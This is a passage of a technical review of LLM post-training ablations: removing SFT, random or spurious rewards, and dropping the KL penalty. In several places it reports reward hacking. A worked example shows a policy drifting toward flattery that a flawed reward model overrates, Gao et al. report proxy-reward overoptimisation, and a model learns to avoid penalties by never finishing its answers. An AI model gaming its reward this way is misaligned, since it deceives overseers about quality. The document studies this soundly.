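The best-known model without SFT is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. They used RLVR, with rules that rewarded correct final answers and a format that separated the reasoning from the answer. They left out SFT because they suspected that imitating human solutions would stop the model from finding better ones. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

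But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, its closing summary gave only the final answer, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. For the next model, R1, the team therefore put back a small SFT stage with thousands of examples before reinforcement learning. They then added a larger round of SFT and a second round of reinforcement learning, which included reward models for helpfulness and safety.

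Guo and colleagues tested the model at each stage, which gives something close to the four scores we need. The table covers only the small SFT stage and the first round of reinforcement learning:

| Benchmark | Base model | Small SFT only | RL only (R1-Zero) | Small SFT + RL | SFT solo effect | SFT removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.6 | 59.0 | 77.9 | 74.0 | 43.4 | −3.9 |
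| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 64.4 | 74.1 | 68.9 | 83.8 | 9.7 | 14.9 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 58.6 | 71.7 | 46.6 | 72.0 | 13.1 | 25.4 |

In mathematics, SFT has a large solo effect and a slightly negative removal effect, so it looks redundant and perhaps a little harmful. R1-Zero beat the finished R1 on problems from a Chinese mathematics olympiad, 88.1% to 78.8%. On IFEval, SFT is far from redundant. Reinforcement learning without SFT lowers the base model's score by 12.0 points, but after SFT it changes the score by only 0.3 points. One explanation is that the reward depended on correct answers and a single format, so it did not reinforce other kinds of instruction-following.

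The mathematics result is less clear than it looks, because the SFT data was made from the solutions of R1-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning. The team sampled these solutions, kept the correct and readable ones, and used human annotators and another model to rewrite them. The "SFT only" model was therefore imitating the results of reinforcement learning, and much of its 43.4-point gain is due to that earlier training.

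It is also unclear how much of R1-Zero's awkwardness came from missing SFT. When the team trained R1, they added a reward for staying in one language, so SFT was not the only remedy for language mixing. R1-Zero was also trained only on reasoning problems. It won 24.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, about half the rate Bhaskar and colleagues reached with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen that also had no SFT but was trained on chat prompts with a reward model. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Bhaskar's team replaced the benchmark's usual judge. Still, R1's AlpacaEval score rose most, from 62.1% to 87.6%, in the final round of reinforcement learning, which included general prompts. Much of R1-Zero's weakness at chat seems to come from what the team rewarded.

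### When reinforcement learning stalls or ends lower

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning without SFT on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. As the responses grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves. The team concluded that the method needs a large base model. However, when they trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, in the same way, it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. What a base model learned in pretraining may therefore matter as much as its size.

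Several other teams have had trouble with smaller base models. In *PEARL*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn planning problems described in words into code that an optimisation program can solve. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-8B-Base, the reward began to fall after about 60 steps and training collapsed. The model couldn't reliably follow the required output format, so the scoring program could not find and run its code. Lu and colleagues took this as a sign that base models need SFT first. That is plausible, but they report no run in which SFT prevented the collapse in the same base model.

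One experiment tested extra SFT on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. With the same tools but no further training, the model solved an average of 36.3% of problems across eight benchmarks. SFT alone raised this to 64.6%, reinforcement learning alone to 70.4%, and both together to 69.6%. The extra SFT was redundant when combined with reinforcement learning, but this is only weak evidence about SFT as a whole, because the model had already learned to follow instructions and formats.

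Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, tested reinforcement learning on a task where a model must combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Without SFT, RL training hardly converged, because the base model followed the task so poorly that nearly every response got a low score. In one run, the reward rose while the success rate stayed low.

Too much SFT also hurt performance when the rules changed. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Performance under the new rule peaked early in SFT and then declined, even as the model kept improving under the old one. Reinforcement learning could recover some of the loss, but only from a middle range of SFT checkpoints, roughly where the model solved 40% to 80% of problems under the old rule. With Qwen, reinforcement learning from checkpoint 800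 raised accuracy under the new rule from 14.1% to 19.7%, while starting from checkpoint 1300 lowered it from 18.0% to 8.6%. Jin and colleagues attribute this range to the mix of rewards, since the model can learn little from comparing attempts when almost all of them fail or almost all succeed.

The study also found damage that a mathematics test would have missed. After 400 steps of GRPO without SFT, Qwen-2.5-7B did slightly better on competition mathematics, but its score fell from 74.5 to 6.5 on a safety test and from 33.9% to 15.2% on the science benchmark GPQA. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%, and a lower score suggests that the model often failed to give a readable answer. The same fault could explain part of the safety result. When SFT came before a similar algorithm, the safety score ended at 72.9. SFT alone had lowered the score slightly, to 70.1, so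 testing SFT by itself would not have revealed any protective effect. However, the two reinforcement learning runs used different algorithms, so SFT may not account for all of the difference.

Reinforcement learning sometimes works without SFT but reaches a lower score than it does after SFT. In *LIBRA*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B to judge whether solutions to hard mathematics problems were correct. Half of the solutions in their test were correct, so guessing would score 50%. Reinforcement learning alone reached 68.9%, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning reached 81.7%. Both runs levelled off after 400 to 500 steps, so more of the same training would probably not have closed the 12.8-point gap. In a separate experiment, SFT alone reached about 77%.

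The source of the SFT data matters here. Zhou and colleagues used responses from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, so dropping SFT also removed what the model could learn from R1. Guo and colleagues saw a similar gap when they trained the same Qwen base model in two ways. More than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning brought it to 47.0% on AIME 2024, while SFT alone on R1's responses brought it to 72.6%. R1 itself had to be trained with reinforcement learning first, but imitating a stronger model can teach a smaller one skills that it would not find through its own trial and error.

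### Which reading fits which result

The interpretation that SFT is dispensable has the least support. It fits Qwen's results on MMLU-Redux, where SFT adds almost nothing with or without reinforcement learning. But MMLU-Redux tests knowledge, which a few thousand example answers are unlikely to improve.

The extra SFT in PEARL appears redundant, as does SFT for Qwen's chat scores under GRPO and, with the caveat about DeepSeek's data, for DeepSeek's mathematics results. In each case the starting model could already produce some responses worth rewarding. The prefix in the chat experiment helped the model do this, so some of the apparent redundancy there comes from the prefix substituting for SFT.

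Poor measurement can also hide what is lost when SFT is dropped. A team that tested R1-Zero only on AIME would have been satisfied with dropping SFT and missed the fall in IFEval scores.

The failures with PPO and Qwen3-8B-Base fit none of the three readings because the loss was large. They are closer to the complementary case, in which reinforcement learning needs SFT, or something like it, before it can work. Jin and colleagues found that format errors in their card game had almost disappeared by the fiftieth of about 1,100 SFT checkpoints. If format is the main obstacle, a little SFT could be enough to get reinforcement learning started.

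## What happens when the reward model is removed or the reward carries no information?

Researchers have tested the importance of the reward in two ways. Some drop the reward model but keep the labellers' preference judgements in the training data, usually by training with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Others keep reinforcement learning but reward wrong answers or assign rewards at random, and random rewards carry no information about which responses are good.

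### The reward inside a DPO model

As the first section showed, a DPO model contains an implicit reward. The reward for a response is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. DPO fits the differences between these rewards to the labellers' choices, the same way developers fit a reward model. Suppose DPO has made the simple account of the Moon landing 20 times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the account with orbital mechanics half as likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, their implicit rewards are 0.30 and −0.07, so the formula predicts that a labeller would choose the simple account 59% of the time. If labellers did choose it, training widens the gap. Training changes the model most on pairs that it still ranks in the wrong order.

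*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, has the subtitle "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". DPO's success shows only that the separate reward network is dispensable, and some DPO runs, such as those by Bhaskar and colleagues, still used one to label the preference pairs.

### DPO against PPO on the same data

DPO uses neither fresh responses nor a separate model that could score responses to new prompts. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, measured the effect on performance. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 after SFT. On each of five preference datasets, they trained one model with DPO and another with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which used a reward model fitted to the same pairs. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks in six categories, and the starting model scored 56.8.

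| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on web answers) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 (votes by volunteers) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF (human labels) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (labels from AI models) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (labels from AI models) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO in every comparison, but only by 0.7 points on average, while the choice of dataset changed the DPO score by 6.3. The differences were larger within individual categories, where PPO was ahead by 2.9 points in coding and 2.3 in safety but behind by 2.5 in truthfulness. The safety gap came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic responses. Training on their votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and to 67.3 with DPO. It is unclear why PPO did less damage, because switching from DPO changes both the reward model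 and the source of the responses.

Ivison and colleagues also varied the quality of the reward model. They first had each reward model pick the best of 16 responses from the starting model. This raised the score on a subset of the benchmarks by 5.8 points with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and by 10.3 points with a 70-billion-parameter one. But when they used the same two reward models for PPO, the average scores were 62.2 and 62.8. Most of that difference came from GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, where the score rose from 53% to 58%.

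The training prompts may have limited what a better reward model could contribute, so this result may not show that reward quality hardly matters. When the team trained on problems from GSM8K's own training set, the 70-billion-parameter reward models raised the best GSM8K score to 62%, from 46% before PPO. All of these reward models were also reasonably good, so to find out how much a model gains from an informative reward, we need to compare training with an informative reward to training with an uninformative one.

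### Rewards by coin toss

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes that comparison easy, because experimenters can corrupt the checker by a known amount. Suppose it rewards a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones. On average, a right answer then earns

$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

more than a wrong one. A perfect checker has $J=1$, a checker that errs 40% of the time in both directions has $J=0.2$, and a coin toss has $J=0$. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such errors and conclude that random ones mostly slow learning down. In one of these studies, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, although the experimenters had flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions. With no flips it reached 75.9%. With half of them flipped, it learned nothing.

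A reward with a little information thus worked nearly as well as one with a lot, and a reward with no information did not help, as theory predicts. But *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found an exception in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a sibling model specialised in mathematics. It trained the model with GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same prompt, and varied only the rule that decides whether a response gets a reward of 1 or 0. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

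| Reward | Which responses score 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those with the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those with the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those with a common but wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of them, by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The model gained 29.1 points when trained with correct rewards and still gained 21.4 when rewards were assigned at random. It eventually gained 15 to 20 points whether each response had a 70% chance of a reward or a 0.1% chance. When no response could earn a reward, the model did not change, because GRPO learns from differences in reward between responses and there were none.

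Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with other base models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models still improved with incorrect rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly did not improve or got worse with spurious rewards, and the OLMo models improved significantly only with correct ones. The team also tried two published methods that train on very weak signals, one using majority votes and the other a single example. Both worked well on Qwen but often brought no gain on other models. *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends random rewards as a standard control.

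### Existing habits and the clipping explanation

A random reward cannot teach a model anything about mathematics, so the gain must come from something the model could already do. Shao and colleagues identified one such behavior, writing Python code. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its responses and made up the output because it could not run the code. These responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random rewards, the model wrote code in more than 90% of its responses.

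Two experiments tested whether the code was a cause of the gain. In the first, making the untrained model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points but lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6. In the second, only responses without Python were rewarded. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward worked as well as before on MATH-500, so code cannot explain the whole gain.

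Shao and colleagues proposed that random rewards can strengthen a habit because clipping keeps the upward and downward pushes from fully cancelling. Without clipping they should cancel, since a good response is as likely to be rewarded as penalized. Clipping is a safeguard that limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token whose probability has risen by more than that gets no further upward pushes but still gets downward ones, and the reverse holds for a token whose probability has fallen by more than 20%.

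For most tokens these two effects are roughly balanced. But a token with a probability of 85% would have to pass 102% to reach the upper limit, which is impossible. Clipping can only help such a token, so random rewards make likely tokens even more likely. In tests by Shao and colleagues, random rewards raised the score by about 21 points with clipping on and gave no reliable gain with it off. However, the runs without clipping were unstable, and some improved by chance. The team presented clipping as a hypothesis in the 2025 version of the paper and as the explanation in the abstract they revised in February 2026.

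Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite. They ran the same kind of training several times, and the model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary part of each update was at least 17 times as large as the part clipping changed. Clipping is therefore probably not necessary for the gain. It may still have contributed in some runs, since results under random rewards vary too much for a few runs to rule this out.

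### Memorised test questions

Another possibility is that Qwen's training data already contained the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had them complete the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial question. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. These results are very hard to explain unless Qwen's training data included MATH-500 problems.

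To test whether memory produced the gain from random rewards, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions of five or ten steps, which no model could have memorised, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of its 16 attempts before training. With random rewards, its gains were small and unstable on the five-step problems and faded on the ten-step ones. Rewarding only wrong answers made its performance collapse.

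In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network for signs of memorization. As they trained Qwen with incorrect rewards, it assigned higher probability to the correct MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text of questions and answers. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell. The team traced the effect to a few middle layers and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting specific neurons in those layers. But they classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which a new habit or a better format could also cause.

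Format explains part of the gain. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the fixed text that marks out a conversation, greatly lowers the base model's score. Much of the apparent learning only restored the score the model had without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by Shao's team, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a few worked examples in the prompt before anyone credits it with better reasoning.

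Some evidence also suggests that memory is not the complete explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often still solved familiar problems after Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in them, which it could not have done by recalling memorised answers. But the spurious rewards helped much less on AIME 2025, which was written after the model's training data ended. The changes there ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5, compared with gains of about 10 points on AIME 2024.

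### Stronger models and later checkpoints

Chen and colleagues think that whether a model gains from random rewards depends on how good it already is. If 14 of 16 responses are right, random rewards can go to at most two wrong ones, so they do little harm. They predicted that a strong model from another family would also gain, and tested a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed when the updates grew too large. It also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve, although MATH-500 may have leaked into its training data as well.

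The result shows that the effect is not confined to Qwen. It is weaker evidence against contamination, because both the Llama base model and its teacher show signs of having seen MATH-500, as the researchers acknowledge. Their mathematics also explains stability better than improvement. With $n$ right answers among $G$ responses, the expected loss from random rewards is $n(G-n)/G$. The loss is 4 for a model that gets 8 of 16 right and 1.75 for one that gets 14 right, but it is also 1.75 for one that gets only 2 right.

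Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the model from the quality of its responses. They took two saved versions, or checkpoints, of OLMo-2-7B. One was from the end of pretraining and the other from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of midtraining on more selective, task-focused data. The team generated responses to newly made school arithmetic problems, assigned random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on exactly the same responses and rewards. They repeated this 16 times for each combination:

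| Source of responses | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Mean gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| End of pretraining | Early midtraining | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Early midtraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Early midtraining | Early midtraining | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

Chen's account cannot explain why the later checkpoint gained more, since both checkpoints received the same accidental rewards for the same wrong answers. Memorisation cannot explain it either, because the problems were new. The difference must lie in what the model had learned before the experiment. The best scores are less impressive than they look, however, because picking the best of 16 runs requires knowing the right answers, and the mean scores are far lower.

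The contrast was sharper when Mao and colleagues let each checkpoint generate its own responses during training. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points and random rewards added 4.3. At the early midtraining checkpoint, random rewards added 26.8 points, mostly because four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. But this was the best result among twelve midtraining checkpoints. Only three had a mean gain above 10 points, and at the worst checkpoint the model lost 11.8 points.

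The effect of random rewards also depends on the prompt. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and kept only an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. Training a midtraining checkpoint on these prompts with random rewards raised its score on real problems from 20.5% to as high as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the score never rose above 23%. This suggests that training strengthened a general way of answering mathematics questions.

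*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) also links the effect of random rewards to the prompts. It reports that random rewards can help when all the prompts come from a narrow field in which the model is already likely to be right, but damage the model's abilities when the prompts are broad. For Qwen, the narrow set had 100 mathematics prompts and the broad set had 10,000 real chatbot conversations, so the number of prompts may explain some of the difference.

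### Dispensable for one base model

Several of these explanations can be true together. Training might elicit code, formatting and memorised answers from Qwen, and clipping is one proposed mechanism. There is good evidence that training draws on what Qwen had already learned, but much weaker evidence about exactly how.

For ablations, the contrast between models matters more than the exact mechanism. The same rewards, training problems and algorithm produced different results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OLMo 2, and Qwen's results on new arithmetic also differed from its results on MATH-500. A team that had trained only Qwen and tested it only on MATH-500 could reasonably have concluded that correct rewards were almost dispensable. Mao's checkpoints come from a single model, and a small amount of extra midtraining data was enough to change how it responded to random rewards. No other ablation of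 post-training shows so clearly that an ingredient can look dispensable because of what the base model learned earlier. The evidence for this is still indirect for Qwen, because nobody outside Alibaba can remove the suspected data and retrain the model.

We cannot extend these results to honesty or harmlessness. The experiments scored models on mathematics and, in Mao's case, some programming and lookup questions, all with right answers that a program can check. Strengthening Qwen's habits helped because those habits were good. Its most common answer was reliable enough that using it in place of the answer key lowered the score by only 2 points. On other questions, a base model's most likely answer may be a popular misconception, and random rewards that made the model more confident in that answer would make it less truthful.

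Ivison and colleagues report that the Llama 2 base model scored 32.7 on both truthfulness and safety. After SFT and PPO on UltraFeedback, it scored 71.5 on truthfulness and 91.8 on safety. Nearly all of the safety gain came from SFT, so a random reward during reinforcement learning might do little harm to a model that was already safe. But the Chatbot Arena result shows that a reward with the wrong information can have a large effect. A direct test would replace the reward model's scores with random numbers in ordinary RLHF, then measure how often the model states falsehoods or helps with harmful requests.

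## What happens when the KL penalty is removed?

In ordinary RLHF, the reward is informative but always partly wrong. The KL penalty is meant to limit the effect of these errors by keeping the policy near the reference model, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. Further away, the policy may find responses that the reward model overrates and learn to give them more often.

Many recent recipes omit the KL penalty with little or no loss of accuracy. But most of the evidence for this comes from math problems with a rule-based reward, where there is no reward model to exploit.

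### Trading reward against distance

Suppose the reference model gives three kinds of response to the Moon question. Clear accounts make up 30% of its responses and deserve a score of 1. Muddled accounts make up 69.9% and deserve 0. The remaining 0.1% flatter the child at length without answering. People would score these −1, but the reward model has a flaw and gives them 3. It scores the other two kinds correctly.

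For any $\beta$, training would end up at the exact solution in the first section, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

| | Clear | Muddled | Flattery | Reward model's score | True score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30.0% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 53.1% | 45.6% | 1.3% | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
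| $\beta = 0.5$ | 66.8% | 21.1% | 12.2% | 1.03 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 9.1% | 0.4% | 90.5% | 2.81 | −0.81 | 6.03 |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | −1.00 | 6.91 |

As the penalty weakens, the reward model's score keeps rising, while the true score rises slightly and then falls sharply. Choosing a model by the reward model's score alone would therefore select the one with the lowest true score in the table.

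A general inequality explains why distance matters. Let $\epsilon(y)$ be the size of the reward model's error on response $y$. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the fact that for any $\lambda > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\epsilon(y)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{\lambda \epsilon(y)}\big]\Big].$$

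The last term depends only on the reference model, so training cannot change it. In the example it is about 0.05 when $\lambda = 1$. At $\beta = 1$ the average error therefore cannot exceed about 0.19, and its actual value is 0.05. This upper limit rules out large average errors for a model that stays close to the reference, provided the reward model is accurate there, but a model that moves far away may or may not have them.

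### The penalty as early stopping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in real language models. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of responses to train and validate smaller "proxy" reward models, which had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against the proxies, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

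The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

which peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. The constant $a$ was about the same for every size of reward model, and $b$ changed smoothly with size, so the team could predict the height of the peak.

Gao and colleagues ran most of these experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one and varied its strength, the gold score at any given distance from the initial model stayed the same. The penalty only made the model settle at a shorter distance, so they compared it to early stopping. It did raise the proxy reward model's score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

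Early stopping is still useful. In the example above, training to a divergence of 6.91 instead of stopping at 0.87 turns a fairly good model into a useless one. A researcher with a gold score can stop at its peak without a penalty, but a developer who has only the proxy can't see that peak. For the developer, a penalty is one way to stop before the divergence reaches a level that past experience suggests is dangerous.

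Gao and colleagues had two reservations about their result. They mostly used PPO's default settings, and had some evidence that the result was particularly sensitive to such settings. PPO also discourages each update from moving the model far from a recent version of itself, which greatly slows drift from the starting model even in runs with no KL penalty. This implicit limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

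### Reasoning models without a penalty

The penalty became less common with the reasoning models of 2025. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops it on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started, whereas RLHF aims to adjust behaviour without moving the model too far. This is a reason to expect the penalty to hinder training, but the recipe's published ablations do not compare runs with and without it. They show accuracy on AIME 2024 rising from 30% to 50% as the team adds other techniques one by one.

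*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares training with and without the KL penalty from the same checkpoint. The team took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses and trained it for one stage with $\beta = 0.001$. They then continued from that checkpoint in two runs, one that kept the penalty and one that set $\beta$ to zero. With the penalty, the model moved quickly back towards the reference model, and its AIME 2024 score improved little from then on. The team therefore left the penalty out of all the models it released. The 7-billion-parameter version gained 13.9 points on average across two mathematics tests and a coding test, although many other parts of the recipe contributed to that gain.

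Here, removing the penalty improved results. But the second stage still used the model from before the first stage as its reference, so the penalty penalized the model for what it had already learned. A team could also avoid this by keeping the penalty and making the first-stage checkpoint the new reference.

Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) give the clearest figures in *Self-Aligned Reward*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with three versions of GRPO, each with and without a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.001$. The scores are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 41.5.

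| What the reward measures | With penalty | Without penalty | Removal effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 53.4 | 54.0 | −0.6 |
| Correctness and brevity | 52.6 | 52.8 | −0.2 |
| Correctness and dependence on the question | 54.1 | 53.3 | 0.8 |

All three differences are under one point, and with a single score for each setting they could easily be noise. Removing the penalty hurt only in the bottom row, where the reward includes a bonus for responses that would be much less likely if the question were missing. This bonus tends to favour short responses. Without the penalty, the model's responses became shorter and slightly less accurate, as one would expect if the penalty had been limiting how far the model optimised for an imperfect measure. However, the responses of the model rewarded for brevity grew longer without the penalty.

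The penalty in this experiment was also very weak. When $\beta$ is 0.001, the standard objective subtracts only 0.007 points from a response that training has made 1,000 times as likely, while a correct answer earns a full point. Removing such a weak penalty doesn't show what would happen if a penalty of 0.05 or 0.1 were removed. Surprisingly, the same coefficient held back the Skywork model. That model had already completed a full stage of training, while Han's team trained for only 500 steps, so the penalty may matter more as training goes on.

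### What else keeps a model near its start

Several other things still limit drift when the penalty is removed. Clipping limits how much the model can change in each round of training, but not the total change, because each round starts from the latest version of the model. At the usual limit of 20% a round, a token's probability could still rise from 1% to 6% in ten rounds. Small learning rates also slow drift, and both *DAPO* and Han and colleagues used a rate of one millionth. A short run leaves less time for drift.

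The least obvious limit comes from training on the model's own samples, which tends to shift probability among responses the model already gives rather than introduce new ones. Suppose a checker gives 1 to clear accounts of the Moon landing, which the reference model produces with probability 0.3, and 0 to everything else. The closest model to the reference that always scores 1 is the reference model with its other responses removed. Its KL divergence from the reference is $-\log 0.3$, or about 1.2, compared with 6.9 for the model that only flatters. Without the penalty, all models that always score 1 are equally good under the objective, however far they are from the reference, so something else would have to steer training towards the closest one.

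Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that training a model on its own samples keeps it closer to the original, even without a KL penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and GRPO. The GRPO runs used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models had moved less far from the original than the SFT models, and their scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. SFT improved the new skill but worsened old ones. The researchers also compared algorithms that differed in whether they used the model's own samples and whether they learned from wrong answers. Models trained on their own samples stayed closer to the original, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers.

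To check that distance from the starting model was what mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small image-recognition task in which they could calculate the closest perfect solution. SFT on that solution preserved more old knowledge than reinforcement learning did. Distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this task and 71% in the language models.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters using GRPO, with the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ set to either 0.05 or 0. They measured the gain on the target task and the loss on other tasks. The balance between the two was similar with and without the penalty, except when they trained Llama models to follow precise instructions. SFT caused much less forgetting when the team regenerated its training responses from the current model at the start of each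 epoch (a pass through the data). Generating the responses only once, from the initial model, was not enough to achieve this reduction.

### Redundancy or substitution?

Han's and Chen's teams used clipping and on-policy sampling (training on the model's own fresh responses) both with and without the KL penalty, so they did not add either to compensate for removing it. If these limits kept the model close to its starting point, the penalty was redundant as a limit on drift. Chen's result is better evidence for this because the team used a penalty coefficient of 0.05, fifty times as large as Han's, and also measured forgetting.

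Showing that the KL penalty is redundant also requires measuring how much it helps on its own. Researchers would have to train with large updates and old samples, with and without the penalty. If the penalty helped little even then, it would be dispensable. That may well be true for accuracy on a task with an exact checker, because accuracy depends only on whether the answers are right, however far the model has moved from its starting point.

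*DAPO* is closer to substitution, because it drops both the KL penalty and the reward model and uses a rule to compute the reward. The stated reason for the rule is to avoid reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in a reward. A correct rule removes those errors, which the penalty guarded against in classic RLHF. A developer who removed only the penalty would lose that protection.

Choosing a checkpoint can also substitute for the KL penalty. If researchers train without the penalty, test the model regularly on held-out questions and keep the best version, they have replaced one form of early stopping with another. The final score may be just as good, but only because they had a reliable test for choosing the checkpoint.

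### Why results with a checker do not carry over

A rule-based reward measures nearly the same thing as the benchmark, since both reward correct answers. With a learned reward model, the reward can rise without the benchmark score rising. This is most likely when nothing keeps the model's responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

Wang and colleagues recently trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, using a learned reward model and no explicit KL penalty. A separate, larger reward model served as the judge. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of pairs, so the one used for training was informative. With GRPO, the judge's score rose by 1.27 at its peak, when the KL divergence from the starting model was about 39. By then the training reward had risen by 2.80. With PPO, the judge's score peaked at 1.20, at a divergence of about 27. After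 these peaks, the training reward kept rising while the judge's score fell.

These results are averages over five runs, more than in most of the no-penalty studies. However, the judge was another reward model, and the main comparison had no run with an explicit KL penalty. The results show that clipping and on-policy sampling do not prevent overoptimisation of a learned reward, but they do not show that a KL penalty would have raised the peak. Gao's results suggest that a penalty would not have raised it, though it might have stopped the model from going past the peak.

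Models can exploit rule-based rewards too. He and colleagues tried a version of their reward that ignored any response cut off at the length limit. Accuracy on the finished responses rose, but more and more responses ran over the limit, and overall accuracy fell. The model could avoid being marked wrong by never finishing, which the team described as apparent reward hacking. A checker's errors may be fewer and easier to spot than a reward model's, but a null result still applies only to the rule the experimenters used.

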